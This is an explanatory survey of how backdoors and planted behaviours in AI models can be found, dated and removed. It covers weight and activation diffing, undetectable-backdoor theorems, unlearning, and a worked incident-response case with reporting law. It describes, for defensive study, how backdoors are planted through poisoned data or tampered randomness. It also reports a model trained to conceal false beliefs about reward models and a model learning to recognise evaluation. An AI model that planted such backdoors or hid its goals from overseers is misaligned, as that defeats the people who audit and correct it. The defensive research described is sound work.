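Comparisons of internal activity have worked on models with up to 32 billion weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with planted facts, bad advice or other narrow behaviours. They ran each model and its trusted version on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activity. They translated this difference into tokens, and also amplified it in the fine-tuned model to see what the model would write.

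An AI agent that had these results and could ask both models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, the best agent did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, and the difference in activity pointed to cats even though the training data never mentioned them.

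Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only predictions, and tested a model with 70 billion weights. For each possible next token *v* after a text *x*, they calculated

Δ*ᵛ*(*x*) = *ℓᵛ*(suspect, *x*) − *ℓᵛ*(trusted, *x*),

where *ℓᵛ* is the score that a model gives the token before converting scores to probabilities. They suggest doing this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, noting the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and then counting which tokens appear most often.

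Other researchers had trained the 70-billion-weight model to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer, and then to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The method brought up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". But Kocher and colleagues had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. Someone without the list would learn that chocolate mattered but not why, and might not recognise the significance of more general tokens such as "math". The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words linked to a belief about answers in Spanish.

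Subtracting weights requires two versions with the same structure. If a developer has redesigned the model since the trusted version, investigators can compare features instead. A crosscoder breaks the activity of two models into a shared set of features, so researchers can see which features only one model uses. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, improved the crosscoder by reserving some features for each model. They compared models from different developers and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected.

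In tests on artificial data, the new version found more of the features unique to one model but also raised more false alarms. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the standard version, by contrast, overestimates what two models share when their internal activity differs greatly. Some features it counted as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models. An investigator who looked only at features unique to the suspect model could therefore miss a planted feature.

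### When legitimate training hides the change

Narrow fine-tuning makes these comparisons unrealistically easy, because nearly every training example changes the model in a similar way. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably. Broad training to make a model useful in conversation left little or no readable trace.

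Kocher and colleagues' method worked better on mixed data, and still outperformed the activity comparison when there was twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. An investigator of pretraining would face far more dilution than that. In Bulut's experiments, poisoned examples made up between 4% and 22% of the fine-tuning data, and detection from the weights fell from 15 of 16 models at the highest share to 11 of 16 at the lowest. The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model was about 25,000 times smaller than Bulut's lowest.

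Using a trusted version closer to the suspect model leaves less legitimate training in the comparison, but the poisoned share can still be tiny. Even if all 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents fell between two K2-Horizon checkpoints saved 5,000 steps apart, they would make up about 0.00025% of the training text in that interval. None of these studies tested such a small share.

### When the trusted version is also compromised

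If the trusted version already contains the backdoor, subtraction removes the evidence along with everything else the two versions share. Khilar's method would also be affected in a second way, because the fine-tunes it uses as clean examples would probably inherit the backdoor from the base model.

The safest choice is a version from well before the earliest sign of an intruder, since investigators may later move that date back, as SolarWinds did. But with an older version, investigators have more legitimate training to sort through. Minder and colleagues tested a modest version of this problem by comparing fine-tuned chat models with the original models from before any chat training. For five sets of planted facts in two models, their agent did about as well as when it compared versions from immediately before and after the planting. The planted facts left unusually strong traces, so a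 comparison with an older version might miss a subtler change.

An investigator could compare the suspect model with both a recent version and an older one. If a suspicious change appeared only in the comparison with the older version, the recent version might already contain it.

### Dating a change by repeated halving

Once investigators have found a sign of tampering, such as a trigger that works, they can compare a series of saved checkpoints to find when it first appeared. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic has used comparisons between versions to follow how, during training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to recognise when it was being evaluated.

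The investigators can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the start of the change, and repeat. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

For example, suppose a trusted version precedes checkpoint 1, the last checkpoint is altered, and the change first appears at checkpoint 700. The investigators test checkpoint 500, which is clean, and then 750, which is altered, so the change came between them. They then test 625, 687, 718, 702, 694, 698 and 700. The tenth test finds checkpoint 699 clean, which places the change between 699 and 700.

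One wrong result can send the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. A test as accurate as GPT-6 Astra's reading of Bulut's weight pages, which caught 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean ones, would give ten correct results in this example about 46% of the time. Testing every checkpoint with a known trigger is usually better than running an open-ended search on each one. Investigators should also test several checkpoints on each side of the apparent date of tampering, because an altered one before it or a clean one after it would reveal a mistake.

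The method also assumes that the change persists once it appears. Further training can weaken a backdoor, and an intruder may restore the original weights. In either case, a clean checkpoint in the middle would not show that all the earlier ones were clean, so investigators might have to test many more. Even a correct date shows only when the behaviour became detectable, and the poisoning may have begun earlier.

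The checkpoints must also be ordered by descent rather than by date, because rollbacks like those in the K2-Horizon run may leave checkpoints from training that did not lead to the final model. Each specialist version that the team later merged would need its own search. Along the main line of pretraining, about seven tests would narrow the change to one of the 90 segments, which the team could then replay.

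## Are there backdoors that no test can find?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their strongest result covers only simple networks, and the known extension to language models is far from practical.

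A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the problem. If the time grows as *n*³, doubling *n* makes the test take eight times as long. Trying every secret key of *n* bits is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. At a billion keys per second, trying all 128-bit keys would take about 10²² years.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test flags backdoored and clean models almost equally often:

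|Pr(flags a backdoored model) − Pr(flags a clean model)| ≤ *ε*(*n*),

where *ε*(*n*) shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of *n*. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would then catch only about 5% of the backdoored models, so its result would tell an investigator almost nothing.

### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem applies to any classifier, but only against black-box tests. Its proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. To find an input on which the two models differ, an efficient test would have to produce a valid signature without the key, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

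Reading the weights might reveal the part of the network that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. But the investigator could not set off the backdoor, so auditing tools that try to provoke hidden behaviour would fail. Seeing one trigger would not help anyone create another. If a request log had kept a triggered input, though, the investigator could run it again to show that the backdoor exists.

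The second theorem holds even against someone who can read all the weights and training data, but it covers only two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. One kind uses random Fourier features and has the form

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))).

The computer draws *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. The other kind is a similar network that uses a different function in place of the cosine.

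The attacker in this theorem follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The numbers still look random but contain a hidden pattern that the attacker can exploit. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Verified training prevents this attack only if the verifier also controls or checks the random numbers.

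### Extensions to larger models

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to some deep networks, and even to testers with unlimited computing power. The result requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, which must compress *n* input values into a much smaller number, *m*. The input values must be whole numbers in a fixed range, and later layers must not greatly stretch or shrink the differences between inputs.

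The gap between a test's detection rate and its false alarm rate is then at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 inputs to 100 gives a bound of about 0.1. The researchers' demonstration, on pictures of clothing, compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives a bound of 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little at that size.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the secret to the earlier Fourier-feature backdoor can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does. That backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the attacker no special power. The newer backdoor does give its owner a special power, though a limited one. The owner can change an input substantially while the model's output barely changes.

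In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to image classifiers already trained by someone else. On one standard image dataset, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. For three scanners, the gap between detection rate and false alarm rate averaged 0.12, compared with zero for guessing.

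Their proof shows that no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with harmless random noise added to its weights. A developer that still had the original could see that someone had changed the weights, and unexplained noise in an approved model would already be a reason to stop using it.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) proved a white-box result using a technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it functions. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique is still far from practical, and even the clean models in the theorem must contain scrambled programs. The theorem therefore does not cover language models trained in the usual way.

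| Result | Models covered | What the tester can see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Answers | The weights may reveal the signature check |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Relies on random numbers that training leaves unchanged |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Some deep networks | Weights | Needs a random first layer that compresses the input |
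| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights | Compares the model with a noisy copy of the original |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Some neural networks and language models | Weights | Impractical; clean models must also contain scrambled programs |

### Spotting a trigger when someone uses it

Even if nobody can find a backdoor in advance, a monitor might recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

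1. The attacker chooses an original model and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer to the trigger, but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

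With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly *ε*, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension of the class of models, up to a constant factor and never worse than guessing. The VC dimension measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. If it is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the error is around 0.1%. If the backdoor instead affects one in a million, the defender may do no better than guess.

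The defence learns many simple substitutes for the model, each from a small random sample of the model's answers, and combines their answers to the suspicious input by vote. A rare backdoor seldom appears in those samples, so a disagreement between the vote and the model's answer suggests a trigger.

With realistic computing power, whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class of models. One exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. For the class of all programs of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues prove that none exists, again under cryptographic assumptions. They also assume that the trigger is chosen at random, which helps the defender. A real attacker could choose the trigger, which would make a backdoor much easier to hide.

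### Do the theorems matter for real attacks?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. On this view, a clean scan can never show that a model has no backdoor. The counterargument is that the theorems assume a skilled attacker who controls training, while real attackers may use much cruder methods.

The assumption about control rules out many attackers. Someone who plants 250 documents on public websites cannot choose a model's random numbers or edit its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors made by poisoning data to be detectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up their traces. An insider, or an intruder who can change training code or stored weights, would have the access the theorems require.

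Skill may be less of a barrier to building such backdoors. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the 2022 result with ordinary scientific software, but only in small models, and nobody has shown that detection is infeasible in those models.

A stronger objection is that training a language model normally adjusts every layer, so the theorems that need an untouched random layer do not apply. This means nobody has proved that such a backdoor would be undetectable in a language model, but a scanner could still miss it.

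The theorems also cover only tests of the model. An investigator could still find signs of tampering in access logs or a changed hash, even if the backdoor itself stayed hidden.

A clean scan still has some value if crude attacks are more likely than undetectable ones. Suppose investigators put the chance of a backdoor at 30% and think one in five such backdoors would be undetectable. If a scanner that catches all the others finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. Further scans could not lower it, because any remaining backdoor would be undetectable.

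### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor, whether or not anyone can detect it, to washing hands without first checking for germs.

Their approach builds on an older way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with *N* hours but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. At least one of the three answers is wrong about 39% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common result is correct about 99% of the time. An attacker who corrupted the answer to one particular question would gain little, because the user never asks that question directly.

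Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain other simple functions. These conditions apply to the task, so the attacker cannot break them by altering the model. But nobody has shown that writing text or code meets these conditions. The method is also useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model.

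A simpler defense is smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This can cancel the effect of a small trigger. The 2022 theorem paper proved that smoothing works under certain conditions if the defender knows how large the trigger can be. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker could corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen one, which would make the average wrong too.

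### How well removal has worked in experiments

Further training on clean data is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. A developer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect. Less extreme backdoors can also survive, and Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened theirs inconsistently.

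Unlearning trains a model to ignore a trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. The six language models tested had about 1 billion to 8 billion weights and up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was three unusual words. Some triggers made the model switch language, mood or letter case, and others made it write a fixed sentence.

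The researchers then trained each model for 20 steps, about 84 million tokens, on text in which normal writing followed one trigger. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the one that switched to French. The two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Training on clean text alone did not suppress any of the backdoors.

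Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also suppressing an attacker's. Planting them can make the model less capable. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 60.3% to 54.0% on a broad exam during that stage, which the researchers attribute to the extra training itself. Removing a backdoor then lowered the score by at most another 0.3 points. The Llama model lost 0.9 points during planting and at most 0.5 during removal.

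The method may also depend on the attacker's trigger resembling the developer's. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of owl emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the new trigger.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that a common kind of unlearning for removing backdoors, which pushes the model away from the bad output, often leaves the trigger active but changes the output it produces. Investigators who checked only for the original output would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

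Purification methods try to clean a model without knowing the trigger. *Lethe* (2025) merges the suspect model with one trained on a small amount of clean data. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what backdoors look like in the weights, then suppresses similar patterns in the suspect model. It reports better results than six other methods and little harm to clean models. An attack unlike any in those pairs would be a harder test.

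Other methods do harm clean models. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied eight removal methods to backdoored image classifiers and to near-identical models without a working backdoor. Seven methods lowered the clean models' accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points on average, and the eighth ruined most of them. Success at removing backdoors also varied with the set-up. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 11 models in one set of experiments but from only one of eight in another.

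These researchers could measure whether the treatment worked because they knew the triggers. Investigators who never found the trigger cannot check whether it still works. If the backdoor is undetectable, a clean scan after the treatment is no more informative than one before it.

### Going back to a trusted version

Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the compromise avoids even an undetectable backdoor, because the new model doesn't use the altered weights. This works as long as the checkpoint, code, data and random numbers are all sound. If the poison was already in text collected from the web, retraining on that text could plant the backdoor again. The developer would also have to discard any training data that the compromised model generated, since a model can pass on traits through text that looks harmless.

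Retraining takes far more computation than unlearning. If an intruder had first gained access to the largest K2-Horizon model at step 400,000 of its 450,000 pretraining steps, the team would have to repeat the last 50,000 steps, then the fine-tuning and merging. Those 50,000 steps are 11% of the pretraining and use about 1.7 trillion tokens, some 20,000 times as many as Bouger and colleagues used to unlearn a backdoor. If the intruder might have arrived earlier, the team would need an older checkpoint and more computation.

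## In what order should a suspected old compromise be investigated?

Investigators should save the surviving records first, then work out when the intruder had access and what that access allowed, and only then examine the models. The early steps take little work, and they narrow what the more laborious tests have to cover.

In an invented case, a developer learns on 1 December 2026 that an intruder has held an engineer's credentials since June. The developer keeps network logs for 90 days and storage logs for a year. It signs the models it releases but not its training data. Pretraining of its current model ran for 30 weeks, from 2 March to 27 September, with a checkpoint every Sunday. The developer released that model in October. The previous model dates from February.

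### Save the evidence before locking the intruder out

The network logs go back to 2 September, and automatic deletion removes another day's logs every night. The developer should stop that deletion at once, along with any clean-up of checkpoints, backups and old versions of data. It should then copy everything to storage that no existing account can change, hash the copies and record who handles them.

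The developer should revoke the stolen credentials only after that, ideally within hours. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, recommends the same order, with forensic copies of the weights made before containment. But if weights are still leaving the network, the developer should cut the connection first and accept the loss of some evidence.

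The developer also has to find every copy of its weights. OpenAI found a forgotten checkpoint still in use about a week after locking down its research model.

This developer never saved a root hash of its storage logs, so it cannot prove the logs are unaltered and has to rely on who had permission to change them.

### Fix the dates and list what the credentials allowed

In the storage logs, the engineer's account first connects from an unfamiliar address on 8 June. Investigators read the account's earlier entries, back to December 2025, and find nothing suspicious. A suspicious entry in April would have moved the estimated start of the intrusion earlier and could have ruled out checkpoints that now look safe. Without the June network logs, investigators cannot learn how the intruder got the credentials or whether the intruder was already inside through another account.

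Disabling one account may not end the intrusion, because the intruder could have collected other passwords and keys. The developer has to replace every secret that the account could read.

Investigators then list the account's permissions from June onwards, which may differ from those it has now. In this case, the account could read every model's weights and change the training data and code, but it could not edit the storage logs or use the signing key. If it could have done either, the corresponding logs or signatures would be much weaker evidence.

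### Look for copying

The storage logs show that on 14 July the account read all 800 gigabytes of the February model's weights. The engineer had no reason to do this and denies it. The July network logs no longer exist, so investigators cannot establish whether the intruder sent the weights out of the network. If the read had happened in October, they could have looked for an outgoing transfer of about the same size.

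A slow leak would be easier to detect than a single burst. The network logs cover 90 of the 176 days since 8 June, so they would still show a leak that continued at a steady rate, but not a burst in July. Cloud companies usually charge for outgoing data, so the July bill might show the burst. But if the developer's service normally sends out a terabyte a day, another 800 gigabytes would add only 2.6% to the month's total.

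If the logs had contained no unexplained reads of any weights, theft from storage would be unlikely, although the intruder could still have copied a backup or a whole virtual server. A matching model found elsewhere would be strong evidence that the weights had left the developer's systems. Otherwise, the developer should plan as if the intruder has the February model.

### Check the files and choose a trusted version

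The stored files of both releases match their signed lists. A mismatch would have pointed to a swapped or damaged file. The February model was finished before the known intrusion, so the developer can put it back into service while the investigation continues. But a thief who has the weights can study them for ways around the model's safeguards. For the October model, the match shows only that nobody has changed the files since October.

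The checkpoints are unsigned, but the storage logs record when each one was written. Investigators could no longer trust an August checkpoint if an account had rewritten it in September.

The training data is harder to check. On 4 August, the account changed 40 files that the training run had not yet used. The engineer can explain 31 of the changes. A backup from May contains earlier versions of six of the other nine files, so investigators can compare the versions line by line. The remaining three files are newer than the backup, and without signatures or older copies, nobody can establish what they originally contained.

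The 2 August checkpoint is the last one saved before the first known change to the data. Comparing it with the October model leaves the least legitimate training to sort through, but it is trustworthy only if the storage logs recorded every change. The 7 June checkpoint predates the first known login, and the 26 April checkpoint adds a six-week margin. Even that margin might be too small. SolarWinds revised the start date of its intrusion to eight months earlier, and the same revision here would mean the intruder had access before training began.

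### Test the later models

Reading the nine unexplained files takes far less work than testing the whole model. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can also target AI tools used for forensic analysis, so investigators who use a language model to read the files should run it in isolation.

Suppose investigators find an odd phrase that repeatedly precedes the same kind of answer. If the phrase also triggers that behaviour in the October model, they have confirmed the tampering. If the behaviour persisted once it appeared, three tests on the saved checkpoints would then be enough to find which of the last eight weeks of pretraining first produced it.

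If the files look harmless, investigators can scan the October model and compare it with the 2 August checkpoint. An unexplained new behaviour would be a reason to retrain, while a clean result would be weaker evidence that the model was not compromised.

Replaying the weeks in which the run used the nine files could reveal an unrecorded change to the code or data. If those files were spread over three weeks, this would take about 10% of the original pretraining computation. A replay that matched the original run would not show that the files themselves were safe.

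The developer should also list every model it merged with the October model or trained on the October model's outputs, since a backdoor could have spread to them.

### Clean the model or retrain it

In this case, the intruder could change the training data as well as read files, so whether to retrain depends on which checkpoint the developer trusts. If the intruder could only read files, the developer would have no reason to retrain, because retraining cannot undo the theft of a model.

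| Restart from | Reason to trust it | Pretraining to repeat | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Predates the first known change to the data | 8 of 30 weeks | An earlier change that the storage logs missed |
| 7 June | Predates the first known login | 16 weeks | Evidence of entry before June |
| 26 April | Leaves a six-week margin | 22 weeks | Evidence of entry before late April |
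| The beginning | Uses no existing checkpoint | 30 weeks | Poison in the original data or code |

Cleaning the existing model costs much less than retraining, but investigators who never found a trigger could not confirm that the cleaning had worked. The February model is a safer stopgap than a cleaned October model.

Suppose investigators still put the chance of a backdoor at 24% after a clean scan. If retraining from 2 August costs $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. But if investigators traced all nine files to legitimate sources and found nothing wrong with them, the chance might fall below 5%, and the developer could reasonably keep the October model.

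### Where published guidance is thin

The Coalition for Secure AI lists model theft and backdoors among the incidents a company should prepare for. It recommends rolling back to a secure version or retraining from a trusted baseline, but does not explain how to decide which version to trust, which was one of the hardest decisions in the invented case.

The framework's section on forensics mostly covers systems in operation and emphasizes keeping prompts, outputs and records of the tools a model used. Of the five questions it suggests for investigators, four concern guardrails, prompts or outputs, and the fifth covers any other manipulation. Its list of useful log fields includes a model's name and version but not a hash of its weights. It advises companies to set data retention goals when they design a system but doesn't suggest how long to keep the data.

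The framework also includes six sample playbooks (step-by-step response plans), none of which covers stolen or altered weights. One covers poisoned training data, but three carefully written files could pass its only two working steps, which are an anomaly scan of the dataset and then a manual comparison of the results with known poisoning patterns.

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) presents the framework and a companion paper on signing models and related files as covering different stages. Signing is meant to prevent tampering before deployment, and the framework is meant to guide the response afterwards. A developer that had not signed its data would still need a method for investigating old changes.

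Government guidance has concentrated on problems other than investigating a months-old change to a model. In May 2026, for example, CISA and agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). More specific methods may be on the way. The speakers at a 2026 event on AI incidents included James Perry, CrowdStrike's head of incident response, whose talk was on a framework for investigating attacks on AI (NIST, 2026).

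### Which events a developer must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone therefore does not count by itself, though some other events do, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

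Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition of a weights incident when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 was broader. It covered unauthorised access to weights if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to a summary on Mondaq. The governor signed the narrower replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

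The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act, goes further. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. It defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so just reading the file can count as exfiltration.

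| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties |
| Weights events that count | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that causes death or bodily injury | The same | Serious breaches, including unauthorised access to or transfer of weights |
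| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, including where it suspects this with reasonable likelihood |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for the first report |
| Further deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for the same risk | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution |

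If investigators in the invented case found the July read on 3 December, a developer that had signed the EU code would have to file its first report by 8 December. The developer would not have to report to California, because nobody had been hurt. New York's law would not yet apply, and the same injury requirement would still exclude the case in January.

If someone later used the stolen model to injure people, the Californian developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The developer might need to match the attacker's model to its own to connect the injury to the theft.

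The tampering is harder to classify under the EU code. Its definition of exfiltration does not mention altered weights or data, but the breaches it lists are only examples, so serious tampering could qualify as a breach. Data protection laws may also apply if the files contained personal data.

### When the developer kept no logs

All these deadlines start when the developer learns or suspects something. A second developer that suffered the same theft but kept no storage logs would never find the July read, and under SB 53 it might never "discover" an incident, even if the theft later led to an injury. A developer that keeps good logs could therefore have more to report than one that keeps none.

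New York's wording closes part of this gap. The governor originally announced a clock that would start when a developer determined that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer could have delayed that clock by putting off the determination. Under the current text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the clock also starts once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, though it still doesn't start for a developer that lacks those facts.

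The EU code goes further by including reasonable suspicion. The second developer would know that an intruder had been able to read its weights for almost six months. It is debatable whether that access alone makes theft reasonably likely. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, interprets the duty as reporting what is known and recording what is missing. A cautious developer could therefore report the stolen credentials, give approximate dates and say that it had no logs to show whether the weights were taken.

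According to the code, evidence may be lost or overwritten before a developer learns of an incident, and developers should keep records beforehand. Developers that sign the code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. That would preserve an investigation's findings, but not network logs deleted before the investigation began.

A duty that began at the time of the theft would be unfair to a developer that had no reasonable chance of noticing it. Requiring developers to keep access logs for a minimum period would address the problem more directly, but neither US law sets one. SB 53 does require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes and transfers, and to follow what they publish, but they can choose whether to promise to keep logs for a set period. A developer that promised to keep storage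 logs for two years and deleted them after 90 days could break the law even if it never discovered a theft.
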